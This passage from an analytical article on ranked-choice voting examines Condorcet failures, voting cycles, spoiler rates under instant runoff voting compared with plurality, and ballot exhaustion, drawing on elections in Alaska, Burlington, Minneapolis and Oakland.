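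Rankings also do not show how strongly voters feel. The 47,407 people who ranked Peltola first and Begich second may have liked Begich almost as much, or may merely have feared Palin. Clelland estimated the results under two other methods. One was approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most marks wins. Assuming that voters who gave a full ranking were all equally likely to approve their second choice, Begich would have won if a little over a third of them had done so. Clelland judged a Peltola win more likely, because voters in St. Louis and Fargo approved few candidates on average in the approval-voting elections held there between 2020 and 2022.

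The other method was STAR voting, in which voters score each candidate from zero to five and the two with the highest totals go to an automatic runoff. Begich would have won a runoff against either opponent, so he only needed to finish in the top two on scores to win the election. Clelland concluded that he almost certainly would have. So even if strength of feeling matters, it does not clearly favour Peltola.

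### The core support criterion

*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis and colleagues, 2023) offers the most precise defence of IRV's result in Alaska. Two of the four researchers worked at the advocacy group FairVote. The paper argues that IRV also follows majority rule for every pair of candidates, but does not let every voter take part in every comparison.

The core support criterion applies to the full order of finish, which in Alaska under IRV was Peltola, Palin, Begich. Relative to any candidate Y, the candidates who finish below Y are "minor" and the rest, including Y, are "major". X's core support relative to Y consists of the voters who rank X highest among the major candidates. The order of finish meets the criterion if, whenever X finishes above Y, X has more core support relative to Y than Y does.

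To compare Peltola with Begich, for example, we look for candidates who finished below Begich. There are none, so all three candidates are major and only first choices count. Palin's voters have no say. When Peltola is compared with Palin, Begich is minor, so Begich's voters count for whichever of the two they ranked higher. The results, using the 2022 ballot totals, are:

| Pair | Core support | All ballots |
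| --- | --- | --- |
| Peltola and Palin | Peltola, 91,266 to 86,026 | Peltola, 91,266 to 86,026 |
| Peltola and Begich | Peltola, 75,799 to 53,810 | Begich, 87,859 to 79,451 |
| Palin and Begich | Palin, 58,973 to 53,810 | Begich, 101,217 to 63,618 |

Hyman and colleagues prove that IRV is the only voting rule that meets this criterion. Whoever finishes last has no minor candidates below them, so they must have the fewest first choices. IRV eliminates this candidate first. Once they are removed, the same reasoning applies to the next-lowest place, and so on up the order.

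The proof also means the criterion cannot be an independent reason to prefer IRV, because it is the IRV count in other words. The defence depends on showing that leaving some voters out of a comparison is fair.

Hyman and colleagues appeal to freedom of association, which includes the freedom not to associate. Parties often let only their own members choose a nominee. Similarly, they argue, it can be right to keep Peltola's voters from deciding which Republican finishes higher. They also think it can be right for voters who oppose Donald Trump to choose a candidate without interference from his supporters, which would justify leaving Palin's voters out of the choice between Peltola and Begich. Begich's voters do get a say between Peltola and Palin. Hyman and colleagues see them as more willing to support another candidate, noting that 79% of them ranked a second choice, compared with 69%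 of Peltola's voters and 64% of Palin's.

The argument has to divide Alaska's voters in two different ways. Dividing them by party separates Peltola's voters from the two Republicans' supporters, but puts Palin's voters on the same side as Begich's. Excluding Palin's voters from the comparison between Begich and Peltola requires dividing voters over Trump instead. Hyman and colleagues acknowledge that such arguments need information that ranked ballots do not contain. The difference in willingness to rank a second candidate is also modest, since almost two-thirds of Palin's voters did so.

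The exclusion changed the result. Of Palin's voters, 34,049 ranked Begich above Peltola and 3,652 ranked Peltola above Begich. These people were voting in a general election for the representative of the whole state, not in a primary, where a party can reasonably keep outsiders from choosing its nominee.

The freedom-of-association argument fits Burlington better. If Kiss and Montroll were competing to represent the city's left, one could argue that Wright's voters should not choose between them, and Kiss had more core support than Montroll. But the mayor would govern Wright's voters too, and 1,513 of them ranked Montroll above Kiss, about three times as many as ranked Kiss above Montroll.

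## Elections with no Condorcet winner

Montroll and Begich each beat every rival head to head. In some elections nobody does, because the head-to-head results form a cycle. Three voters are enough to produce one, as Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox*, show:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
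| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of voters makes up each majority.

These ballots have no Condorcet winner, so no counting rule can elect one. Whoever wins, two of the three voters prefer the same losing candidate to the winner. Every possible result also has a spoiler under any rule that decides two-candidate contests by majority, including plurality, IRV and all Condorcet methods. If A wins, for example, removing B leaves a contest between A and C, which C wins.

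A cycle needs more voters whose rankings follow its direction than voters whose rankings follow the opposite direction. A voter who ranks A, B, C agrees with two of the three majorities above and disagrees with one, while a voter who ranks C, B, A agrees with one and disagrees with two. A ballot that ranks only A increases A's margin over B by one and reduces C's margin over A by one, so it doesn't change the sum of the margins. The three winning margins therefore add up to the number of rankings in the cycle's direction minus the number in the opposite direction.

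### Minneapolis Ward 2 in 2021

*The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (McCune and McCune, 2021) reports that this race was the first documented American election with no Condorcet winner. The incumbent, Cam Gordon of the Green Party, faced four challengers: Robin Wonsley Worlobah, a democratic socialist; Yusra Arab and Tom Anderson of the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, Minnesota's branch of the Democrats; and Guy Gaskin, a Republican.

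Worlobah had 2,763 first choices, Arab 2,719, Gordon 2,508, Anderson 982 and Gaskin 546, according to City of Minneapolis' *2021 City Council Ward 2 election results* (2021). Officials eliminated Anderson, Gaskin and the write-in candidates together. Graham-Squire and McCune sort the remaining ballots as follows:

| Number of ballots | Highest of the three | Next | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
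| 801 | Gordon | Arab | Worlobah |
| 1,177 | Gordon | Worlobah | Arab |
| 822 | Gordon | none | none |
| 908 | Arab | Gordon | Worlobah |
| 756 | Arab | Worlobah | Gordon |
| 1,572 | Arab | none | none |
| 1,299 | Worlobah | Gordon | Arab |
| 1,088 | Worlobah | Arab | Gordon |
| 492 | Worlobah | none | none |

Arab now had 3,236 votes, Worlobah 2,879 and Gordon 2,800. IRV eliminated Gordon, whose ballots gave Worlobah 1,177 more votes and Arab 801. Worlobah won the last round by 4,056 to 4,037, and a recount later reduced the lead from 19 votes to 13.

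The other two comparisons complete the cycle. Arab beats Gordon by 4,324 to 4,099, even though more of Worlobah's voters ranked Gordon second (1,299) than Arab (1,088). Gordon beats Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, counting the 908 of Arab's voters who ranked Gordon second. The three margins of 19, 225 and 73 add up to 317, which is also the difference between the 3,173 rankings that follow the cycle's order and the 2,856 that go against it.

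In a three-way cycle, the winner under IRV depends on which candidate finishes third. Eliminating Gordon elects Worlobah, eliminating Worlobah elects Arab, and eliminating Arab elects Gordon. Gordon was 79 votes behind Worlobah. If 80 of the voters who ranked Arab, Gordon and Worlobah in that order had put Gordon first, IRV would have eliminated Worlobah. Arab would then have beaten Gordon by 4,244 to 4,179, despite losing 80 first choices.

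The third-placed candidate also varied within the ward. In precincts 1 and 5, Worlobah came third, and Arab would have beaten Gordon by 944 to 939. In the other nine precincts, Gordon came third, and Arab would have beaten Worlobah by 3,153 to 3,141. Arab would have won a separate IRV count in each part of the ward but lost the combined count.

Arab was a spoiler by the removal test, because Gordon wins when Arab is deleted from the ballots. But Gordon, unlike Montroll, would not have beaten every other candidate head to head. McCune and McCune think all three candidates had a legitimate claim to victory. Worlobah won under IRV and had the most first choices, Arab wins under the Borda count, and Gordon beats Worlobah head to head.

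Condorcet methods don't settle the matter either, because their backup rules can elect different candidates. One such method, minimax, elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the minimax winner, which is correct if the size of a defeat means the number of votes for the other candidate. That number was 3,708 for Worlobah's defeat, 4,056 for Arab's and 4,324 for Gordon's. If size means the margin, Arab wins, having lost by 19 votes. Todd and Volić's own method, BallotRank, also elects Arab. Baldwin's method, which Foley and Maskin proposed, would eliminate Gordon and elect Worlobah if unranked candidates share the leftover points.

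Minneapolis let voters rank only three of the five candidates, so longer rankings might have removed the cycle.

### Oakland's school board in 2022

The second American contest without a Condorcet winner was the November 2022 election for Oakland's District 4 school board seat. Its three official candidates were Mike Hutchinson, Pecolia Manigo and Nick Resnick. McCune (2023) points out in *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* that this is a clearer case than Minneapolis because voters could rank all three candidates.

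Resnick had 10,015 first choices, Hutchinson 8,227 and Manigo 8,190. IRV eliminates Manigo, and Hutchinson beats Resnick in the last round. But Resnick beats Manigo head to head, and Manigo beats Hutchinson. The two cycles have very similar margins:

| Election | Head-to-head result | Votes | Winner's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minneapolis | Arab beats Gordon | 4,324 to 4,099 | 51.3% |
| Minneapolis | Gordon beats Worlobah | 3,708 to 3,635 | 50.5% |
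| Minneapolis | Worlobah beats Arab | 4,056 to 4,037 | 50.1% |
| Oakland | Resnick beats Manigo | 12,352 to 11,753 | 51.2% |
| Oakland | Hutchinson beats Resnick | 12,421 to 12,165 | 50.5% |
| Oakland | Manigo beats Hutchinson | 11,370 to 11,322 | 50.1% |

Todd and Volić report slightly different margins, including 46 votes instead of 48 for Manigo over Hutchinson, but find the same two cycles. The differences probably come from how they processed imperfect ballots.

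Only 37 first choices separated Manigo from Hutchinson, and a counting error reversed their order. In the first count, the county's software wrongly excluded ballots whose first rank was blank or named a write-in candidate. It excluded 115 votes for Hutchinson and 37 for Manigo, so it eliminated Hutchinson, and Resnick beat Manigo. Resnick took office on December 9. The county announced the mistake on December 28, Resnick later resigned, and Hutchinson took the seat in March 2023.

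Oakland's cycle causes less disagreement among Condorcet methods. Minimax elects Hutchinson however one measures the defeats, and so does BallotRank. But Resnick wins under four of the five versions of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tested.

### How often ballots produce no Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections:

| Collection | Contests | No Condorcet winner | Share | Average candidates or options | Average voters |
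| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American elections | 538 | 2 | 0.4% | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 14 | 1.3% | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australian elections | 328 | 0 | 0% | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 | 26.4% | 9 | 33 |

The averages for online polls cover only those that had a Condorcet winner.

Much of the gap between the United States and Scotland arises because American elections far more often produce a first-choice majority, which guarantees a Condorcet winner. Fox and Bruyns's collection has 193 American contests without such a majority, including the two with cycles, a rate of 1.0% compared with Scotland's 1.3%. With only two American cycles, the remaining difference could easily be chance.

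*An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023) reports a similar figure for another large dataset, with no Condorcet winner in 13 of 1,171 elections (1.1%). The absence of such cases among Australia's 328 contests is weaker evidence of a difference than it may seem, because a sample of that size would contain none about 4% of the time even if each contest had a 1% chance of lacking a Condorcet winner.

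Because the Scottish elections filled several seats, the lack of a Condorcet winner may not have affected the result. In Aberdeenshire's West Garioch ward in 2022, Moray Grant, Sam Payne and Hazel Smith formed a cycle, and each beat the other five candidates. They won the ward's three seats. Two of the 14 Scottish contests may involve ties instead of cycles, since Todd and Volić mark the minimax results for those two as tied.

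A cycle can also occur among losing candidates when there is a Condorcet winner. In their larger study, McCune and McCune found this in two of New York City's 2021 Democratic council primaries, in districts 27 and 32. Such a cycle makes it harder to rank the losers, but not to identify the Condorcet winner.

### Surveys from 59 countries

Few countries hold ranked elections, so Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. The surveys asked people to rate how much they liked each party or presidential candidate on an 11-point scale. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and putting unrated options last.

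They found no cycle in the 212 parliamentary elections and only one in the 41 presidential elections, which was in Peru's 2011 election. To see whether the cycle could be an accident of who answered the survey, they drew 10,000 new samples from the same respondents. About 74% had no cycle. When they weighted the responses to correct for under-represented groups of voters, the cycle disappeared, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of the samples.

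The published study therefore reports no robust cycle in any of the 253 elections. Barbaro and Kurella's January 2025 discussion paper of the same title had reported no cycles "with only one exception", Peru. Both papers use the same data, so the change reflects a stricter view of that doubtful case.

This evidence covers many more countries than the ballot data, but it is less direct because the study uses ratings rather than votes and treats each country as a single district. The study also leaves out most U.S. presidential elections, because the surveys for those elections asked about only two candidates. Earlier research had identified two likely cycles in national elections, in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016.

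### Why close results rarely form a cycle

Several close head-to-head results are not enough to produce a cycle. In the 2017 Dutch survey, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results, with margins of only 15 and 8, would have created a cycle.

The most direct way to reverse both results is to add respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third, but only 50 of the 938 respondents had that ranking. Most others would help reverse at most one result or would strengthen the existing ones. Barbaro and Kurella conclude that random sampling would almost never produce the combination of respondents needed to reverse both.

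Fewer than 20% of respondents ranked D66 last of the three parties, because it stood between the other two politically. A cycle among three candidates can't occur if one of them is never ranked last, and it is unlikely if one rarely is.

The American ballots fit this explanation. When single-choice ballots are excluded, 28% of Ward 2's voters ranked Worlobah last of the final three, 31% ranked Gordon last and 41% ranked Arab last. In Oakland, the last-place shares were 29% for Hutchinson, 29% for Manigo and 42% for Resnick. Neither contest had an obvious candidate in the middle. By the same measure, only 13% ranked Montroll last in Burlington, and only 6% ranked Begich last in Alaska. A centre squeeze requires a widely acceptable compromise candidate, and a cycle is more likely without one.

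### Why online polls are different

The 22,309 online polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where people can set up a ranked vote. Only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner. Some of the other 26.4% may have had ties rather than cycles, since a tie can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. For example, if one of two voters ranks A, B, C and the other ranks B, A, C, then A and B tie, and neither beats every other option.

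Ties are common in small groups. If ten voters choose between two options at random, the chance of a 5–5 split is about 25%. With 10,000 voters, the chance of a tie is 0.8%.

*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) measures the effect of ties in a varied set of rankings, including rankings from the Tour de France and rankings of cities. A Condorcet winner existed in 86% of these "elections". In another 8%, at least one option was unbeaten but tied with another option. Ties therefore explain more than half of the cases without a Condorcet winner. City rankings were the most extreme case, with a Condorcet winner in only 37% and an unbeaten but tied option in another 28%.

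Small groups also produce more accidental majorities. Suppose 52% of a large population prefers A to B. In a random sample of 33 people, B would win about 41% of the time. In a sample of 5,125, the average number of voters in the Scottish elections, B would win about 0.2% of the time. A few such reversals can turn a clear order of preference into a cycle.

A Condorcet winner must beat two others when there are three options and eight others when there are nine, so more options create more opportunities for ties and reversals. Having few voters does not by itself make cycles common. Morton counts 216 ways for three voters to rank three candidates, and only 12 of them lack a Condorcet winner.

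## How often a losing candidate changes the result

When an election has no Condorcet winner, or the Condorcet winner loses, at least one loser would beat the winner head to head. Removing enough of the other losers would then change the result, so Burlington, Alaska, Minneapolis's Ward 2 and Oakland's school board race all had spoilers in the sense that researchers use. Many supporters of ranked-choice voting say the method prevents spoilers, partly because they define the word differently.

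### Competing definitions

Researchers disagree about how many losing candidates to remove at once when testing for a spoiler. Calia and colleagues remove one at a time, as does the Wellesley College project. In their study of 182 American elections, Graham-Squire and McCune count any set of losers whose removal changes the winner, and so do Fox and Bruyns. Allowing sets can only increase the number of elections found to have spoilers. It makes no difference when there are three candidates, because removing both losers leaves only the winner.

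Neither version depends on whether the candidate was weak or similar to another candidate. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked-choice voting, does consider similarity. Hutchinson's *Defining the spoiler effect* reserves the term for elections in which "votes in a majority bloc are splintered between several candidates" and the minority wins. Hutchinson's first example is Ross Perot, the independent who took 19% of the vote in the 1992 presidential election. Hutchinson argues that neither Sarah Palin in Alaska nor Kurt Wright in Burlington was a spoiler by this definition.

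| Test | Palin, August 2022 | Wright, 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removing this candidate alone changes the winner | yes | yes |
| Removing some set of losers changes the winner | yes | yes |
| Split a majority bloc, according to FairVote | no | no |
| Had the fewest votes of the last three | no | no |
| Lost head to head to both of the other two | yes | yes |

Most voters with a preference between Begich and the Democrat, Peltola, preferred Begich, but they divided their first choices between Begich and Palin, which looks very much like a splintered majority. Hutchinson argues that Palin did not split the Republican vote, since many of Begich's supporters ranked Peltola second, but Begich lost because of how Palin's supporters voted.

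Brubach, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections*, suggest two checks for vote-splitting. One is whether the spoiler's voters preferred the candidate who would have won without the spoiler to the actual winner. Palin's voters preferred Begich to Peltola by 34,078 to 3,659, and Wright's preferred Montroll to Kiss by 1,513 to 495, so both elections meet this test.

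The stricter check also requires the other candidate's voters to prefer the spoiler to the remaining candidates. Begich's voters preferred Palin to Peltola by 27,070 to 15,478, so Alaska was a case of vote-splitting even on this check. Burlington was not, because Montroll's voters preferred Kiss to Wright by 1,332 to 767. Hutchinson's argument therefore works better for Wright than for Palin.

Hutchinson also argues that under any electoral system, who wins depends on who runs. Brubach and colleagues note that no reasonable rule avoids spoilers in every election. Some rules, however, would have avoided them in these two. A Condorcet method elects Begich in Alaska whichever losers are removed. Fox and Bruyns found the same for all five of their versions of the Borda count.

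Palin was not a spoiler in November 2022, when she, Begich and Peltola ran again, this time for a full term. Palin again finished about 5,000 votes ahead of Begich, but Peltola was now the Condorcet winner. The fourth candidate, Chris Bye, had less than 2% of the vote.

### How spoilers relate to Condorcet winners

If a losing candidate X beats the IRV winner head to head, X would win if all the other losers were removed. Ties aside, such a candidate exists in every contest where the Condorcet winner loses and in every contest without a Condorcet winner.

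Todd and Volić found that two of 538 American contests had no Condorcet winner, and they discuss two others in which the Condorcet winner lost. They did not test for spoilers, but these cases imply that in at least four of the 538 contests (0.7%), removing one or more losing candidates would change the result.

With three candidates, there is no spoiler if IRV elects the Condorcet winner. Removing either loser leaves a two-candidate contest, which the Condorcet winner wins. With four candidates this is no longer guaranteed:

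| Number of ballots | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | B | W | A | D |
| 24 | D | A | W | B |
| 21 | W | A | B | D |
| 20 | A | W | B | D |

W is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 56 to 44, B by 65 to 35 and D by 76 to 24. IRV eliminates A, who has 20 first choices, and all 20 ballots move to W. W now has 41 votes, B has 35 and D has 24. IRV eliminates D next, D's ballots also go to W, and W beats B by 65 to 35.

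If D is removed from the ballots, D's 24 voters count for A from the start. A then has 44 votes, B has 35 and W has 21, so IRV eliminates W, and A beats B by 65 to 35. D is therefore a spoiler, even though W, the Condorcet winner, won with D in the race and D lost to every other candidate by 76 to 24. D's supporters ranked A second and W third, so they got a worse result than if D had not run.

D's presence protected W from a centre squeeze, and other spoilers of this type work the same way. A Condorcet winner remains one when rivals leave, so removing losers can defeat that candidate only by creating a Condorcet failure in the smaller field. This requires at least three remaining candidates.

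### Rates under IRV

| Source | Contests | What the test removes | Result under IRV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McCune and Wilson | 170 American | single losers and some sets | 2 (1.2%) |
| Graham-Squire and McCune | 182 American, no first-choice majority | single losers and some sets | 3 (1.6%) |
| Calia and colleagues | 444, public and organizational | single losers | 5 (1.1%) |

Graham-Squire and McCune found spoilers in three of 182 elections, those in Burlington, Alaska and Minneapolis's Ward 2. Assuming the elections are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the spoiler rate is about 0.3% to 4.7%. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in the other 179, and the search found no spoilers there. The pattern in the four-candidate example is possible, but the search did not find it. The search could not check every set of losers in elections with very many candidates.

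McCune and Wilson's count, published in 2023, covers many of the same elections. The two spoiler elections they found were almost certainly Burlington and Ward 2. They also created artificial elections by drawing real ballots at random, and Graham-Squire and McCune report that these too had low spoiler rates.

Redrawing ballots is a mild test because it makes only small random changes to the vote. In San Francisco's 2020 District 7 race, Melgar, the Condorcet winner, avoided elimination by 797 votes. Redrawing those ballots would typically change that margin by about 150 votes, so almost no redraw would eliminate her. A good or bad week of campaigning could move many more votes than redrawing does.

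The five spoilers that Calia and colleagues found are hard to reconcile with their other results. Their percentages for all 521 single-seat elections, including those in unions and similar organizations, imply five contests without a Condorcet winner and eight Condorcet failures. All 13 must contain a set of losers whose removal changes the result. The spoiler test covered fewer elections and removed only one loser at a time, but the difference between five and 13 adds to the doubts about this dataset.

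The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy removed losing candidates one at a time from its American, Australian and Scottish ballots and concluded that IRV and Condorcet methods are the least susceptible to various kinds of spoiler effect. In Scotland's actual elections, which fill several seats, Brubach and colleagues found that removing a loser changed at least one winner in 49 of 999.

### Plurality on the same ballots

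Calia and colleagues found 29 spoiler candidates under plurality (6.5%) and five under IRV (1.1%) in the same 444 elections. Two candidates can each spoil the same plurality election, so the number of spoiled plurality elections may be lower than 29.

The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *IMD Team Shares RCV Research in The Conversation* reports that in the Institute's study, ranked-choice voting "performed much better" than plurality on measures that included spoilers and vote-splitting.

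With three candidates, simple logic guarantees that IRV does at least as well as plurality. Miller (2023), in *Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect*, sorts all possible three-candidate elections by the order of first choices and the head-to-head results. In this table, Leader, Second and Third refer to the candidates' order on first choices:

| Head-to-head results | Spoiler under IRV | Spoiler under plurality | Example |
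| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader beats both others | none | none | Alaska, November 2022 |
| Second beats both, Leader beats Third | none | Third | San Francisco District 7, 2020 |
| Second beats both, Third beats Leader | none | Second and Third | Pierce County, 2008 |
| Third beats both, Leader beats Second | Second | Second | Alaska, August 2022 |
| Third beats both, Second beats Leader | Leader | Second and Third | Burlington, 2009 |
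| Cycle: Leader beats Second, Second beats Third, Third beats Leader | Second | Second | – |
| Cycle: Leader beats Third, Third beats Second, Second beats Leader | Leader | Third | Oakland, 2022 |

Miller gets eight types by splitting the top row in two, according to which of the other two candidates beats the other. The examples from San Francisco, Pierce County, Burlington and November 2022 use only the last three candidates.

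Every type of election with a spoiler under IRV also has one under plurality, but some types have a spoiler only under plurality. In Pierce County's race for county executive, for example, Shawn Bunney led on first choices but would have lost head to head to both Pat McCarthy and Goings. Plurality would have elected Bunney, and removing either McCarthy or Goings would have changed that result. IRV elected McCarthy, the Condorcet winner, and had no spoiler among the three.

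If the test allows removing several losers at once, an election with no spoiler under plurality also has none under IRV, however many candidates run. Suppose no removal of losers changes the plurality winner, W. Then W has the most first choices in the full field and in every smaller field that includes W. IRV eliminates only the candidate with the fewest votes, so it never eliminates W, whichever losers were removed beforehand. The spoiler rate under IRV on a given collection of ballots therefore cannot be higher than the rate under plurality.

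The difference between how often spoilers occur under plurality and under IRV depends on the elections. Miller estimated it for 2,642 constituency contests in English general elections from 1992 to 2010, almost all of them between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. These were plurality elections, so Miller used the actual votes as first choices and estimated second choices from national surveys. Spoilers occurred in 11.3% of the contests under plurality and 4.6% under IRV.

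These estimates are less reliable than counts of ranked ballots. Some people probably voted tactically for a party other than their favourite, and the method applies the same pattern of second choices to a party's supporters everywhere in the country. But the English contests suggest what happens where three parties regularly compete, which American ballot collections rarely show.

The spoiler rate depends heavily on the third-placed candidate's share of first choices. Under IRV, Miller found no spoilers when that share was below about 10%. The rate was about 1% to 8% when the share was between 10% and 25%, and more than 50% in still closer contests. Plurality followed a similar pattern but had higher rates, and its first spoilers appeared when the third candidate had about 7% of first choices.

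The American cases fit this pattern. When three candidates remained, the third-placed candidate had 28.5% of the vote in Alaska, 28.9% in Burlington, 31.0% in Oakland and 31.4% in Ward 2. But a strong third candidate is not always a spoiler. Nguyen had 29.6% at the same stage in District 7, and removing either of the two losing candidates would not have changed the result.

### Adding a near-identical candidate

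Instead of removing a candidate, researchers can test for vote-splitting directly by adding a copy of one and seeing whether the winner changes. Voting theorists call such copies clones. *Split Cycle* (2020) illustrates the idea with an imaginary ranked election in Florida in 2000, where Al Gore and Ralph Nader are clones because no ballot ranks George W. Bush between them.

IRV is immune to exact clones. When IRV eliminates one copy, that copy's ballots move to the other, which then has all the votes the original would have had. If IRV eliminates a rival before either copy, the rival had fewer votes than each copy, and so fewer than the original would have had. The rivals therefore drop out in the same order as they would against the original alone, and if the original would have won, one of the copies wins.

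The Institute's researchers added a copy of a leading candidate to real ballots. They varied the chance that each ballot would rank the copy above the original, from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points, and measured how often the result changed.

Under plurality, the outcome depends heavily on the percentage of the original's votes that the copy takes. Suppose the original has 55 votes and a rival has 45. If the copy takes 10% of the original's votes, the original still wins with 49.5. If it takes 20%, the original has only 44 and the rival wins, even though 55% of voters prefer both the original and the copy to the rival. If it takes 50%, the original loses unless it started with more than twice the rival's votes. These rates measure how vulnerable plurality is to a given amount of splitting, but not how often such candidates run.

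IRV's immunity to clones largely determines the result of this test in advance. If every voter ranks the copy next to the original, the only possible change is that the copy wins instead. A good score therefore confirms that IRV works as designed, but it is not evidence about Burlington or Alaska. As *Split Cycle* points out, immunity to clones does not prevent all spoiler effects. In Burlington, Wright was not a clone of Montroll, because many voters ranked Kiss between them.

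Real voters may also leave one of two similar candidates off their ballots. Suppose A would beat B by 52 votes to 48, but C, who is similar to A, takes 20 of A's votes. IRV eliminates C, and A still wins if all 20 of those voters ranked A second. If five of them ranked only C, B wins 48 to 47. In Alaska, 21% of Begich's supporters ranked nobody else, although Palin belonged to the same party.

### Does IRV eliminate spoilers or only move them?

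Ballots from four American elections show that ranked-choice voting does not eliminate the spoiler effect. The effect occurs in about 1% to 2% of American ranked-choice contests without a first-choice majority. Graham-Squire and McCune write that supporters often claim the method will eliminate the effect or almost eliminate it. The weaker claim is fair for American contests overall, but not for close three-way races.

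The claim that IRV prevents spoilers is strongest for minor candidates. Ties aside, the candidate with the fewest first choices can never be a spoiler under IRV, because IRV eliminates that candidate first anyway. In a three-way election like Florida's in 2000, if Nader's voters had preferred Gore to Bush, IRV would have eliminated Nader and transferred those votes to Gore. Miller considers minor candidates like Nader the most troublesome spoilers under plurality voting, and sees preventing such spoilers as a distinctive virtue of IRV.

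In a larger field, a fairly weak candidate could still be a spoiler by outlasting someone even weaker, as D did in the four-candidate example with 24% of first choices. But the spoilers in the four American cases (Wright, Palin, Arab and Resnick) were all among the top two when three candidates remained.

STAR Voting, a group that campaigns for the scoring method of the same name, argues that IRV has a vote-splitting and spoiler problem similar to plurality's because each ballot supports only one candidate in each round. IRV does count ballots this way, so in Alaska, Palin's voters could not help Begich while Palin was still in the race.

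In some elections, IRV replaces one spoiler with another. In Burlington, plurality would have elected Wright, with Kiss and Montroll each spoiling the other's chances. IRV elected Kiss and made Wright the spoiler. A first-choice leader can be a spoiler under IRV but never under plurality, where that candidate wins. In Alaska, by contrast, Peltola wins and Palin is the spoiler under both rules.

But in many elections, IRV removes the plurality spoiler without creating another, as in Pierce County and among the last three candidates in District 7. IRV never creates a spoiler where plurality had none, if the test allows removing several losers at once. Calia and colleagues' figures suggest that IRV prevents about five in six plurality spoilers, while Miller's suggest about three in five. The claim that IRV only moves the problem is therefore wrong too, though it is closer to the truth where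 three parties are strong.

Condorcet methods do better still on this measure, because they can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner. Among Graham-Squire and McCune's 182 elections, this happened only in Ward 2, a rate of 0.5% compared with 1.6% for IRV. The difference is two elections, Burlington and Alaska. Mathematica's *A Head-to-Head Comparison of Alternative Voting Rules* reports a "stark" gap between Condorcet methods and other rules in more than half a million simulated Senate elections, on measures that included resistance to spoilers. The gap in real American elections has so far been much smaller.

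## Ballots that leave candidates unranked

The failure and spoiler rates from real elections depend on ballots that many voters left partly blank. Across 430 single-seat contests, Calia and colleagues found that an average of 41.8% of voters ranked only one candidate. Some of these voters may have liked the other candidates equally, but others probably had preferences they did not record. If enough preferences are missing, the head-to-head counts can produce the wrong Condorcet winner, or a cycle that would not have appeared with full rankings.

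### Why voters stop ranking

Only 26.4% of voters in those 430 contests used every available rank, and the average voter used 59% of them. The share who ranked only one candidate varied widely across contests, with a standard deviation of 21.3 percentage points.

Some of this variation comes from one-sided contests, where a second choice is unlikely to matter. McCune and Wilson excluded contests where one candidate had more than 70% of first choices. In the remaining American contests with three candidates, the median share of ballots ranking only one candidate was about 35%. McCune and colleagues give a figure of 34% for contests with four candidates. In Alaska's special election of August 2022, 56,309 of 188,582 voters (30%) ranked only one candidate, according to Clelland.

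Voters who support a front-runner have less reason to rank other candidates, because the count will probably never reach their second choice. Consistent with this, *Rate of “Bullet Voting” Depends on Candidate Strength*, from the advocacy group FairVote, reports that in 73% of elections, the winner's supporters cast single-choice ballots at a higher rate than other voters did. Calia and colleagues suggest that habit also matters, since most Americans are used to marking one name. McCune and colleagues point out that candidates may also ask their supporters to rank nobody else.

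Ranking also takes effort, and some voters may find it harder than others. Coll (2021) cites evidence of possible differences by age, gender, and race or ethnicity. But FairVote's *New York voters love ranked choice voting* reports that race and income did not significantly predict whether voters in New York's 2025 mayoral primary used more than one ranking. It also reports that 78% ranked at least two candidates.

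Some voters leave candidates unranked because the ballot limits how many they can rank, as in Minneapolis, where the limit is three, and New York City, where it is five. With a limit of three, voters can still fully rank four candidates, because the one left off must be last, but they cannot fully rank five. By this test, the limit prevented a full ranking in 72 of the 182 American contests that Graham-Squire and McCune studied.

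### Winners without a majority of all ballots

Because exhausted ballots leave the count, an IRV winner may have the support of less than half of everyone who voted. Graham-Squire and McCune found that this happened in 95 of their 182 contests, none of which had a first-choice majority:

| | Contests | Winner below half of all ballots | Share of contests | Average winner's share when below half |
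| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit prevented a full ranking | 72 | 57 | 79% | 43.9% |
| Full ranking possible | 110 | 38 | 35% | 47.7% |

The lowest share was 24.3%, in San Francisco's 2010 District 10 supervisor race. Where voters could rank every candidate, no winner's share was below 42.2%. The ranking limits probably do not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because a limit prevents a full ranking only when many candidates run, and large fields produce more exhausted ballots even without a limit.

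Burnett and Kogan (2015), in *Ballot (and voter) “exhaustion” under Instant Runoff Voting*, studied more than 600,000 ballots from four local elections. None of the winners had a majority of all the votes cast, according to the abstract on Election Law Blog.

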